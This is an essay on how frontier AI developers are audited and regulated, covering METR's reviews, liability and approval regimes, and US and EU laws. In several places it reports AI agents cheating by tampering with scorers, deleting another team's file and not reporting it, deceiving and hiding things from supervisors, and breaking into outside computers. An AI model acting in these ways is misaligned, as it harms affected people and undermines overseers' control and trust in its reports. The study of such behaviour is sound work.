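Anthropic published its next report, *Risk Report* (2026), in August. Part of it concerns misalignment, the danger that a model will pursue aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic divided its argument about this danger into eight claims, including that the models were unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities" and that the company had considered the possible dangers thoroughly enough. An auditor can check separate claims like these more easily than a general assurance that a model is safe.

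In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed one section of Anthropic's risk report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto or redact the review but removed nothing. METR made minor changes after Anthropic commented.

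The outside reviewers' best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that this kind of assessment would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

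A safety argument based on a model's limited abilities stops working as those abilities grow. If models were a year away from being dangerous at the old rate of progress, they would be six months away at twice that rate. A regulator could reasonably accept the October review for the models it covered, but the review would be a poor reason to let the company train their successors.

For its November review of the report's section on automated research, METR had the much deeper access it had used to study acceleration. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, this time for the models that existed on July 15, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

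METR could also compare the public report with the private one. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled the pace. Its private report gave a central estimate just below a twofold speedup, which it thought more likely too high than too low, and added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public wording made the company sound more certain than it was, and only someone who had seen both versions could have noticed.

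### Testing every developer in the same way

Reviews of one company's argument do not show whether its models behave better or worse than a competitor's. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own tests. One test measures how often AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking many steps on a computer, cheat to finish ordinary work, for example by tampering with the program that scores them. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space on a shared system. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

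Gray Swan put 20 models through the same 25 scenarios and repeated the runs. The table gives the results for six of them.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---:|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

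Developers differ widely, but Google's three models also differ from one another by a factor of almost eight. A company's reputation for safety would therefore be a poor substitute for testing each model.

Each figure is an average over the scenarios, so it doesn't show how the cheating is distributed among them. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, as would a model that cheated in 4% of runs in every scenario. An engineer could perhaps fix the first model by changing how it handles one kind of task, but the second would be harder to correct and predict.

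In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute measured cheating by having an AI monitor read the full record of each model's reasoning and actions. The institute counted as cheating any action that broke the rules or went beyond the task's permitted scope. It checked the monitor against cheating that people had found, and treated the results as lower bounds because the monitor might have missed some cases. An automated monitor can read far more records than people can, but an auditor that relies on one must also check the monitor's accuracy.

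Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers cannot train their models on them. This makes the scores harder to manipulate, but it also stops outsiders from checking the questions, so readers have to trust Gray Swan. The tests only work on a finished model, so they cannot replace an inspection of a developer's next training run.

### The employer's engineers on the 737 MAX

An expert with full access may still fail to report a danger if the company controls the expert's career. The Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies American aircraft, does not have enough specialists to check everything itself, so it has long let some of the manufacturers' employees check designs on its behalf. Boeing's employees did much of this work on the 737 MAX airliner.

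The Boeing 737 MAX had software that could automatically push its nose down in response to a single sensor. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, after false readings triggered the software, and 346 people died. A US House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly in a simulator in 2012, and had judged the result catastrophic. Several Boeing employees acting for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) knew about this test, but none told the agency. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents in this role said they perceived undue pressure.

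These employees had the skill, records and access an auditor needs. But they depended on Boeing for their jobs, and the company was trying to get the aircraft certified quickly and cheaply. In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve each such employee and introduced penalties for supervisors who interfere with their work. The law reduces the conflict of interest but doesn't remove it, because the employees still work for the manufacturers.

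METR is in a better position because its staff do not work for Anthropic, but it still depends on AI companies in other ways. It lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as companies that have given it access to their models and free use of them. In its November assessment, METR acknowledged that criticising a company's redactions could affect its later access to companies.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too close to the people it examines. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Financial auditors have to avoid such ties, and Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated someone at the audited company would normally have a conflict of interest.

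METR's published criticism of Anthropic is evidence that METR does not simply approve whatever the company writes. But outsiders cannot tell whether an auditor with weaker ties to the company would have been harsher, and a legislature should not have to rely on the character of one group.

### Changing who chooses and pays

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives strong evidence that auditors' incentives matter. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported figures just below the legal limit when the true figures were above it. The economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues ran the experiment on 473 factories with the state's regulator and published it in 2013. For about half of the factories, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements.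 Later they also paid auditors more for accuracy.

These auditors were 80% less likely than the others to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution. The researchers changed several things at once, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from random assignment alone. Legislators could copy the whole arrangement for AI by charging every developer a fee and having a public body choose the auditors.

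AI companies still choose their own evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR would have access similar to an employee's, and set out the company's criteria for evaluators, including that they should not own shares in Anthropic. Anthropic and other companies have also pledged in a White House accord to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Brundage and colleagues want researchers to look urgently for ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the audited company. They also propose standard contracts, so that a company cannot shop around for a lenient auditor, and a waiting period before anyone moves between a developer and its auditor.

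Rotation is another remedy governments have tried in finance. Since 2002, American law has required the partner in charge of a listed company's audit to step down from that role after five years. The European Union generally requires such companies to change audit firms after ten. A new team is less likely to protect friends at the company or defend earlier judgements, but it has to learn the company's systems from scratch. Rotation would be difficult in AI, where a developer may have only a few competent auditors to choose from.

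### Nothing settled to audit against

An auditor checking whether a model might resist human control has no legal limit to apply and no instruments to measure with, unlike the auditors who checked pollution in Gujarat. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is too soon to talk about "verifying" and "auditing". Companies rarely make standardised claims that can be clearly proved or disproved, and there is no settled method for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control. A model may also do well on a benchmark because its training taught it to game that test.

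Anthropic's eight claims about misalignment illustrate her point. They are more specific than most, but they include judgements that a risk is "low" or that harm is "somewhat likely" to be prevented. Two competent auditors could read the same evidence and disagree about whether it supports those words, even if both were independent and had full access.

Auditors can already check some claims, such as whether a network is isolated, whether the company ran the tests it promised and whether managers stopped training when a model reached a stated score. Legislators could require audits of these procedures now. They could also ask for published opinions on misalignment, without treating them as certificates of safety. Cotra wants the evidence itself to be open, because researchers cannot develop better standards if they see only an evaluator's judgement.

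Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation and whose standards would need final government approval. They model it on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal. Such a body can stop auditors from competing to be lenient, but it cannot provide scientific methods that have not yet been developed.

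### Too few qualified people

METR needed the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks to study one question at one company. Suppose that auditors had to examine the four kinds of risk that Brundage and colleagues list, at the twelve companies whose safety frameworks Stelling and colleagues scored, every quarter. At the same rate, they would need about 120 specialists:

2.5 × 4 × 12 = 120

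Many people who could audit AI models can earn more by building them, as the job offer to METR's team member suggests. Brundage and colleagues recommend an accreditation programme to train and certify more auditors. They also recommend letting audit firms form groups or hire subcontractors so that no single firm needs every kind of expert. Companies have started to spread the work among auditors. Anthropic, for example, also uses SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Requiring full audits of every developer immediately would probably lead to hurried audits, so a legislature could begin with the few companies that train the most capable models.

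### Evidence that the public cannot see

Some redactions protect people. If an evaluator published the prompts that made a model explain how to build a biological weapon, readers could use them. Other redactions protect a company from competitors or embarrassment, and an outsider usually cannot tell why a passage was redacted.

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, propose that researchers make weaker claims when their evidence is harder to check. Researchers who release everything needed to repeat a test could draw the usual conclusions from it. If publishing the evidence would be dangerous, they would show it to a confidential panel or approved auditors, and could then make a strong but qualified claim. If they could not show it to them either, they could describe the result but not use it to argue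 that a model was safe enough to release.

Under this scheme, METR's assessment of research acceleration would probably count as a strong but qualified claim, because METR saw the evidence and described what was missing. A second team with the same access could strengthen the claim by reaching an independent conclusion. The proposal would apply only to papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, so companies could still publish safety claims on their own websites without meeting the conference's rules.

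Competing companies will sometimes admit the same outside auditor. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the danger from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. That is a better record than in the November assessment, when Anthropic feared helping its competitors. Companies may be more willing to reveal evidence about dangers than about how they make progress, but a regulator would need both.

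Auditors who hold secrets from several developers are an attractive target for thieves. In August 2026, METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers had stolen a key to public AI models, and that in May they had probed its systems. METR believes that the attackers reached no sensitive information, but it called the incidents near-misses and spent more on security. A law that gives auditors access to model files should therefore hold them to the same security rules as the developer.

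### Access that a company can withdraw

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators with the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Gyges objects that a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors, whereas Anthropic could take back any authority METR has there. The NRC similarly stations inspectors at every American commercial nuclear reactor site, and the owners cannot send them away or stop an inspection halfway through, as Anthropic did with the check of its computing power.

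A legal right of access works better when the auditor must also report what it finds. Since 1995, American law has required financial auditors who discover serious illegal conduct to tell the company's board if managers do not correct it. The board then has one business day to inform the Securities and Exchange Commission, and if it does not, the auditor must do so. An equivalent duty for AI would require an auditor to tell a regulator if a company had ignored a stopping condition, even if the auditor's contract required confidentiality.

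Even permanent access and a duty to report may not be enough. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open warnings from its supervisors when it failed in March 2023, and the Federal Reserve's own review concluded that the supervisors had not pushed the bank hard enough to fix its problems. Those supervisors had legal powers they could have used, whereas METR can publish a warning about an AI company but cannot make the company stop a training run.

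## Disclosure, liability or prior approval

Prior approval would give a regulator the power to stop a training run, a power METR lacks. Many people who take the dangers of AI seriously still oppose prior approval, because they think the law can make developers careful without making them ask permission.

### Building freely and paying for the harm

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that liability should be the main way of governing AI. A company that trains a frontier model puts other people at risk and does not bear the cost of that risk. If it had to pay, Weil argues, it would look for dangers that no official had thought of. He doubts that regulators could write adequate rules, because nobody yet knows how to make a very capable AI system safe. A jury would also know more than a regulator, since it would be judging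 a specific failure that had already happened.

American courts usually apply a rule of negligence, under which an injured person must prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, recall a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugs had none, but the court still found the owner at fault, because a receiver cost little compared with the lost cargo. The judge, Learned Hand, later turned this reasoning into a formula. A defendant is negligent if

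*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the cost of a precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it and *L* the size of the loss. If a $1 million test would remove a 1% chance of a $500 million loss, *P* × *L* is $5 million, and a developer that skips the test is negligent.

Under strict liability, a company that blasts rock with dynamite must pay if a stone hits a passer-by, however careful the company was. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil wants courts to treat frontier AI the same way. He points out that in a negligence case, a court asks whether a driver who hit someone was speeding or texting, but never whether the trip was worth the danger. Similarly, a developer that had run all the usual tests would probably escape liability for negligence, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards were likely to fail.

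Ramakrishnan, another law professor, argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that Weil underestimates negligence law. Pennsylvania's highest court has said that a company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug it should know is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan expects juries to take a similar view of a developer that releases a model it cannot control.

He is more worried about strict liability. Suppose a model teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to hack into a crypto wallet and steals the money. A developer that had to pay for every such theft would make its model worse at teaching programming to everyone. Weil would use subsidies to make up for the lost benefits. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would still leave the developer with a reason to block particular answers, and that officials could hardly subsidise those answers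 one by one.

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill, avoids much of this problem by applying strict liability only to catastrophes. A frontier developer would be liable without proof of fault if its model caused at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Victims would not have to show what went wrong inside a company whose records they had never seen. However, a company is less likely to be able to pay for larger harms, so the bill relies on liability in the cases where it works worst.

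### When the company cannot pay

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed people and companies that own less than the harm they might cause. A company with assets *A* can lose no more than *A*. If it has a probability *p* of causing harm *H*, it therefore expects to pay

*p* × min(*H*, *A*)

Once *H* is larger than *A*, the company loses nothing more by making the possible disaster worse.

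Ramakrishnan imagines a developer that has $5 billion in assets and might cause $200 billion of damage. It can choose between three safety programmes that differ in cost and remaining risk. The table adds the losses that the developer and the public could expect under strict liability.

| Safety programme | Cost | Remaining risk | Damages the company expects to pay | Company's total | Expected harm to everyone |
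|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $50 million | $60 million | $2 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $25 million | $75 million | $1 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $5 million | $205 million | $200 million |

The company does best with the basic programme. The comprehensive one would cost it $190 million more and spare the public $1.8 billion of expected harm.

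Ramakrishnan argues that negligence works better in such cases, because a company that takes enough care may owe nothing. His figures support this only in part. If buying the advanced programme were enough to avoid liability, the company would buy it, because $50 million is less than $60 million. But it would not buy the comprehensive programme to avoid damages, since even certain protection from liability would save it only the $50 million in damages that it expects to pay with the basic programme. *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers* (Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, 2005) also disputes the usual view that negligence works better when defendants are insolvent.

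Compulsory insurance restores some of the incentive, because a company whose premium depends on its risk pays for the danger in advance. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites strong evidence from environmental law that inability to pay weakens companies' incentives, and some evidence that compulsory insurance improves results. Weil would require more cover for models with more dangerous abilities. A developer that could neither buy a policy nor raise enough capital to insure itself could not deploy its model, which makes the requirement close to prior approval by an insurer instead of a regulator.

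But insurers have limited assets too, and they have no reason to charge for harm above a policy's limit. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps the American nuclear industry's liability for an accident at the insurance available to it, but, as Kierans and colleagues note, the cap doesn't limit the accident itself. After a large enough catastrophe, there might be no working courts to sue in.

### Punishing near misses

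Weil accepts that ordinary damages cannot deter harms that nobody could pay for. He would therefore make companies pay for the risk of a catastrophe when a smaller accident reveals it. In his example, a company uses an AI system to run a trial of a risky drug. The system struggles to find volunteers, so it deceives and pressures people into joining and hides this from its supervisors. The drug makes 100 participants seriously ill, causing $100,000 of harm to each and $10 million in total.

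The accident shows that the system would deceive people to reach a goal, and a more patient system might have waited until it could do far more damage. Suppose the jury decides that deploying it carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is

0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion

Dividing this among the 100 victims gives each $20 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish or deter rather than to compensate for a loss.

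Courts would have to change their practice to allow this. They usually award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and in 2003 the US Supreme Court said that few awards above nine times the ordinary damages would be constitutional. Weil's award is 200 times those damages. The figure of 0.2% would also be hard to defend, and at 0.02% each victim would receive only $2 million. Weil fairly answers that a regulator has to estimate the same risk with less information, but jurors who have just heard about an accident may overestimate how close it came to a catastrophe.

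The scheme also depends on how often near misses happen. Suppose a company can pay at most $10 billion for each one. If there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, courts can make companies pay for catastrophes costing up to $10 trillion. If there are only ten, the limit is $100 billion. Weil sees no strong reason to expect near misses to be rare, but writes that if they are, legislators may need to consider requiring prior approval, as the FDA does for medicines.

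*Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* acknowledges that companies might also prevent near misses without making a catastrophe much less likely. For example, a developer could train its model not to deceive people in drug trials, but the model might still deceive people elsewhere.

Ramakrishnan's main objection, which applies to every form of liability, is that the threat of lawsuits discourages companies from looking for dangers in their own models and reporting them, because what they find may be used as evidence against them. This matters especially in AI, where most of the experts and evidence are inside the companies. A developer already facing ruinous claims might also gamble on a riskier model, because only a huge success could save it. In 2024 Ramakrishnan argued in *The Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the best way to regulate AI. Two years later, as dangerous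 abilities emerged in AI models, he concluded that rules enforced before harm occurs were "urgently required".

### Gathering evidence before writing strict rules

Supporters of disclosure agree that too little is known about the risks, and conclude that the law should first be used to gather evidence. In September 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have put stricter duties on frontier developers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) then covered public transparency, risk assessment by outside parties, whistleblower protection and the reporting of harmful incidents. California's SB 53, passed later that year, put this approach into law.

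*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), sets out the reasoning. Because companies have most of the expertise, the law lets them design their own safety practices, but it requires them to disclose the evidence behind those practices and gives public bodies the power to check. This is meant to ease what the study calls an evidence dilemma. If legislators act too early, they may entrench rules that do not work, but waiting may expose people to serious harm. A law passed in 2023 might have required a test that every model could pass by 2025. OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* similarly asks for institutions that can experiment and "update standards over time".

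Disclosure costs much less than approval, and it provides information that an approval regime would also need. But legislators can start with strict rules and revise them later. Cambridge required approval for gene-splicing experiments from the start and relaxed its rules as scientists learned more, so a government can restrict a technology while learning about it.

The first clear evidence might also be a disaster. Mark and Scher observe that governments have usually acted after disasters. The United States, for instance, created the Federal Aviation Administration in response to a 1956 collision between two airliners over the Grand Canyon. Airlines could keep flying after that crash, and later passengers benefited from the new rules, but a catastrophe that killed most people would leave few to benefit.

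How likely the disaster is to come first depends on the ratio that matters for punitive damages. If near misses and catastrophes strike at random and there are *k* near misses for each catastrophe, the chance that a catastrophe comes before any near miss is

1 ÷ (*k* + 1)

That is about 0.1% for 1,000 near misses, 9% for ten and 50% for one. Disclosure is therefore a good strategy for dangers that first appear in small accidents, provided somebody acts on them.

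The California report also counted simulations and the experience of other industries as evidence, and did not tell legislators to wait for harm. Some AI risks have already produced warnings. Singer and colleagues write that in the year after SB 53 passed, models exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. They call the law a first step and want California to strengthen independent evaluation and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. A disclosure law would better address the worry about disasters if it also specified which findings would empower officials to stop a project.

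One federal proposal goes further than disclosure but stops short of prior approval. It would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, to evaluate frontier models before release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that CAISI could not block a release, and that developers could go ahead if it missed a deadline. If CAISI had too few staff to finish on time, models could therefore be released without a completed evaluation. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year.

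### What delay costs

Officials who approve a dangerous medical product may have to answer for the deaths it causes. If they delay a good one, people die of diseases it would have treated, and hardly anyone blames the officials. Critics of prior approval say this makes regulators too cautious.

Medicines provide the best evidence. In 1962, Congress began to require proof that a new drug worked, not just that it was safe. The economist Sam Peltzman projected how many new drugs companies would have introduced if earlier patterns had continued, and concluded in 1973 that the law had cut the number by more than half. But the number also fell in countries without such a law, so part of the decline probably had other causes.

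In 1992, Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and the agency accepted deadlines in return. Tomas Philipson and three other economists compared the speed of reviews before and after this change and used drug sales to value earlier access. They reported in 2008 that the faster reviews were worth the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. Drugs that companies submitted in this period and later withdrew for safety reasons accounted for at most about 56,000 lost years of life. The economists got the larger figures by converting money into years of life, not by following patients. They compared fast approval with slow approval, so their study does not show that patients would do better with no approval requirement.

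Deadlines can also make reviews worse. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues compared drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. They reported in *The New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008 that the odds of a later safety withdrawal were about five times as high for the drugs approved just before a deadline. Few drugs were withdrawn, so the true ratio could be much lower or higher. FDA staff also disputed some of the data.

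Thalidomide shows how much harm a regulator can prevent. Companies in dozens of countries sold it as a sedative from the late 1950s, and about 10,000 children were born with severe malformations because their mothers had taken it. In the United States, the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept asking for better evidence of safety, and the drug never went on sale. The 17 known American cases were linked mostly to tablets that a company had given doctors for trials. West Germany had thousands of cases despite its smaller population. Although this was not a designed experiment, the difference is too large to be chance.

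Researchers have measured the harm from closing nuclear plants better than the harm from licensing them. In a 2019 working paper, Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated how Germany would have generated its electricity if it had not shut reactors after the 2011 Fukushima accident. They estimated that the closures caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mainly through pollution from the coal plants that replaced the reactors. Weil says that American nuclear rules almost entirely stifled the industry and that nuclear power is about as safe as wind and solar. Both may be true, but he does not measure how much regulation contributed to either.

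A similar calculation for AI would compare the benefits people lose while they wait with the risk that a review removes. Suppose a new model would save 20,000 lives a year that older models could not, and a review takes six months. The delay would lead to 10,000 deaths. If the danger is an accident that would kill a million people, the review has to lower the probability of the accident by one percentage point to save as many lives as are lost to the delay. If the accident would kill all eight billion people, lowering the probability by one in 800,000 is enough. Long reviews are therefore easier to justify for catastrophic risks than for ordinary ones, but only if they reduce the risk.

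### Who would control the licences

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. An approval regime encourages this because large companies can gain both from lenient treatment of their own projects and from rules that keep competitors out. An application that costs $20 million is a small expense for a company with $20 billion in revenue but could bankrupt one with $50 million.

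In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and a founder of fast.ai, made this argument against *Frontier AI Regulation* and noted that many of that paper's authors had ties to OpenAI or Google. He worries more about concentrated power than high prices. People with full access to a model can retrain it and use it for anything, while everyone else gets a restricted service. If AI becomes very powerful, he argues, licensing would leave this advantage with a few companies and the officials who choose them, and others would then try to steal the models or take over the institutions that control them. Howard would regulate dangerous uses, such as connecting AI to a chemical laboratory, and encourage developers to share models openly so that more people could find and fix threats.

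His argument depends on the claim that developing a model harms nobody, because a model does nothing until someone uses it. But developers use models while building and testing them, and Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' computers during tests. Open models do help defenders, but they also help attackers, and the developer cannot recall them if attackers turn out to benefit more.

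Power over frontier AI is also already concentrated. Ramakrishnan describes a handful of companies that together spend hundreds of billions of dollars, with no licensing regime to protect them. Licensing could concentrate power further. A legislature could limit this by exempting smaller models, requiring the regulator to publish its reasons for each decision, letting rejected applicants appeal, and barring officials from going straight to work for a company they have licensed.

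The government might also abuse its power, for instance by refusing a licence to a company that had criticised it. A standard such as "the public interest" would make this much easier than a rule that examiners can test, such as a requirement that a training network be isolated.

Capture would do the most damage if approval also protected companies from being sued. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) describes proposals under which certified companies would be safe from most lawsuits, while strict liability would apply to uncertified AI. This would give companies a strong reason to seek certification. But if the certifier were too lenient, victims of a dangerous model might have nobody to sue.

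### Licences and freedom of speech

In the United States, a company could challenge a licensing law under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. The Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech. In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule requiring him to get a government licence before publishing an encryption program he had written. A federal court agreed that his source code, the version that people write and read, was speech. On appeal, the judges did not extend this to object code, which only machines read. Mark and Scher infer that the First Amendment probably protects the training algorithms that engineers write and discuss, but probably not a model's weights, the numbers that training produces.

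A law that makes people get permission before they speak is a prior restraint. If courts treated AI licences as prior restraints, Mark and Scher expect them to require clear standards, prompt decisions and a right to go to court. The government would also have to justify each refusal. This conflicts with a prior safety requirement, which makes the developer prove its project is safe. A developer could therefore win a case in which neither side could show whether its planned model was dangerous.

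Courts would not demand these safeguards for a law they considered content-neutral, meaning that it did not single out particular messages or subjects. Conditions on data centres, security and isolated networks would therefore be the easiest to defend in court. Rules about what a model may write, such as a ban on instructions for biological weapons, are more open to challenge, though they might also survive. In 2010, the Supreme Court let the government forbid a charity from teaching peaceful conflict resolution to two designated terrorist groups, without proof that either group was about to attack the United States.

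The government would find it much harder to stop researchers from publishing, because it would have to show that publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. In 1979, a judge blocked a magazine article that described how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material. American law therefore gives the government more room to require approval for large training runs than to keep the underlying ideas secret.

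### Which rule suits which risk

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) identified four factors that should decide between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and what each system costs to run. Frontier developers know more about the risk than regulators do, which favours liability, but they could not pay for a catastrophe, which favours regulation. Disclosure and audits make regulation more practical by reducing the gap in knowledge, but they do not make developers more able to pay.

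The answer therefore differs from one AI risk to another, even for the same model.

| Harm | Can people undo it or stop it spreading? | Could the developer or its insurer pay? | Would smaller failures probably come first? | Most suitable rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice to individual users | The developer can correct the model | Yes | Yes | Liability |
| An AI agent that deletes a customer's files | Usually | Yes | Yes | Liability, with incident reports |
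| Election disinformation | Partly | Perhaps, but nobody could sue | Yes, if someone collects the evidence | Disclosure |
| Theft of a dangerous model | No | Not if thieves use it for a major attack | Not reliably | Approval of security before training |
| Help with a biological weapon | No | No | Perhaps in tests | Approval before training and before release |
| A very capable model that escapes human control | Perhaps not | No | Perhaps not | Approval before training, or prohibition until safety is shown |

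A legislature could use all three approaches for a single company. It could require every frontier developer to disclose its tests and incidents, leave ordinary injuries to the courts, and require prior approval only for training runs that might lead to the harms in the last three rows. It would have to keep liability in place for approved projects, because a licensed company still needs a reason to fix dangers that the regulator missed.

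## What the law requires of AI developers now

As of December 2026, neither the European Union, China, nor any American state requires a company to get approval before training a frontier AI model. Western laws mostly let companies write their own safety rules, then require them to publish and follow them. China's government writes the rules itself, but applies them when a company wants to offer a service to the public. After several AI models attacked outside computers in 2026, American legislators began to propose much stricter laws, a few of which would affect how companies build models.

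### California, New York and Illinois

Congress has passed no law on the safety of frontier models, so the states have acted first. By July 2026 they had enacted about 150 AI laws, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026). Only California, New York and Illinois had set broad safety duties for frontier developers.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The largest of them must publish a framework that explains how they test for catastrophic risks, protect their models from theft and respond to incidents. The law lists the subjects a framework must cover, but lets the company decide which tests to run and how much risk to accept. A company could set a very high tolerance for risk without breaking the law,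 as long as it published its framework and followed it.

Under California's SB 53, developers must post a report before they make a new frontier model available to third parties, as Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB 53* explains. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Developers have 15 days to report a serious incident, or 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. SB 53 covers internal use as well as release, but it doesn't require anyone to decide before training whether the project should go ahead. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges in its findings that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

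New York's legislature at first went further. The version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the law close to California's. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that New York also dropped a requirement for outside audits, after months of negotiations in which the industry had a heavy influence.

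*With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) calls the remaining differences between the two states' laws "minor but meaningful". New York gives companies 72 hours to report a serious incident, creates an oversight office in its financial regulator and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

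Illinois restored the audit requirement in SB 315, which its governor signed on July 6, 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), some duties begin in January 2027, but large developers do not need a framework or an audit until January 2028. The auditors will check whether a company has followed its own framework. If a company's framework included only a single easy test of whether its model helps with biological weapons, the company could pass its audit by running that test.

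All three states count a developer as large if it had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year (KPMG, 2026). Revenue is a poor guide to danger before a technology is on sale. A laboratory could raise $10 billion from investors, sell nothing and train a very powerful model without having to publish a framework, though California would still require it to report serious incidents. California's legislators saw part of the problem, and wrote in SB 53 that they might need further laws because smaller companies' models could one day pose a significant catastrophic risk.

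### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act places special duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed or will pass this threshold. Under the Commission's guidelines, companies should estimate the number of operations before a large training run starts, so officials may hear about a model before it exists. But the company does not have to wait for a reply before training the model.

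Companies must test these models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission approved in 2025, explains how they can comply. A company that follows the code sets its own acceptable level of risk, but it has to justify that level to the Commission's AI Office in a report due by the time the model goes on the market. It normally has to bring in outside evaluators too. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, so it has to show in some other way that it complies with the law.

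Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model or appoint experts to test it, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. These powers are stronger than those of any American state because an official can reject a company's safety argument and act on that judgement.

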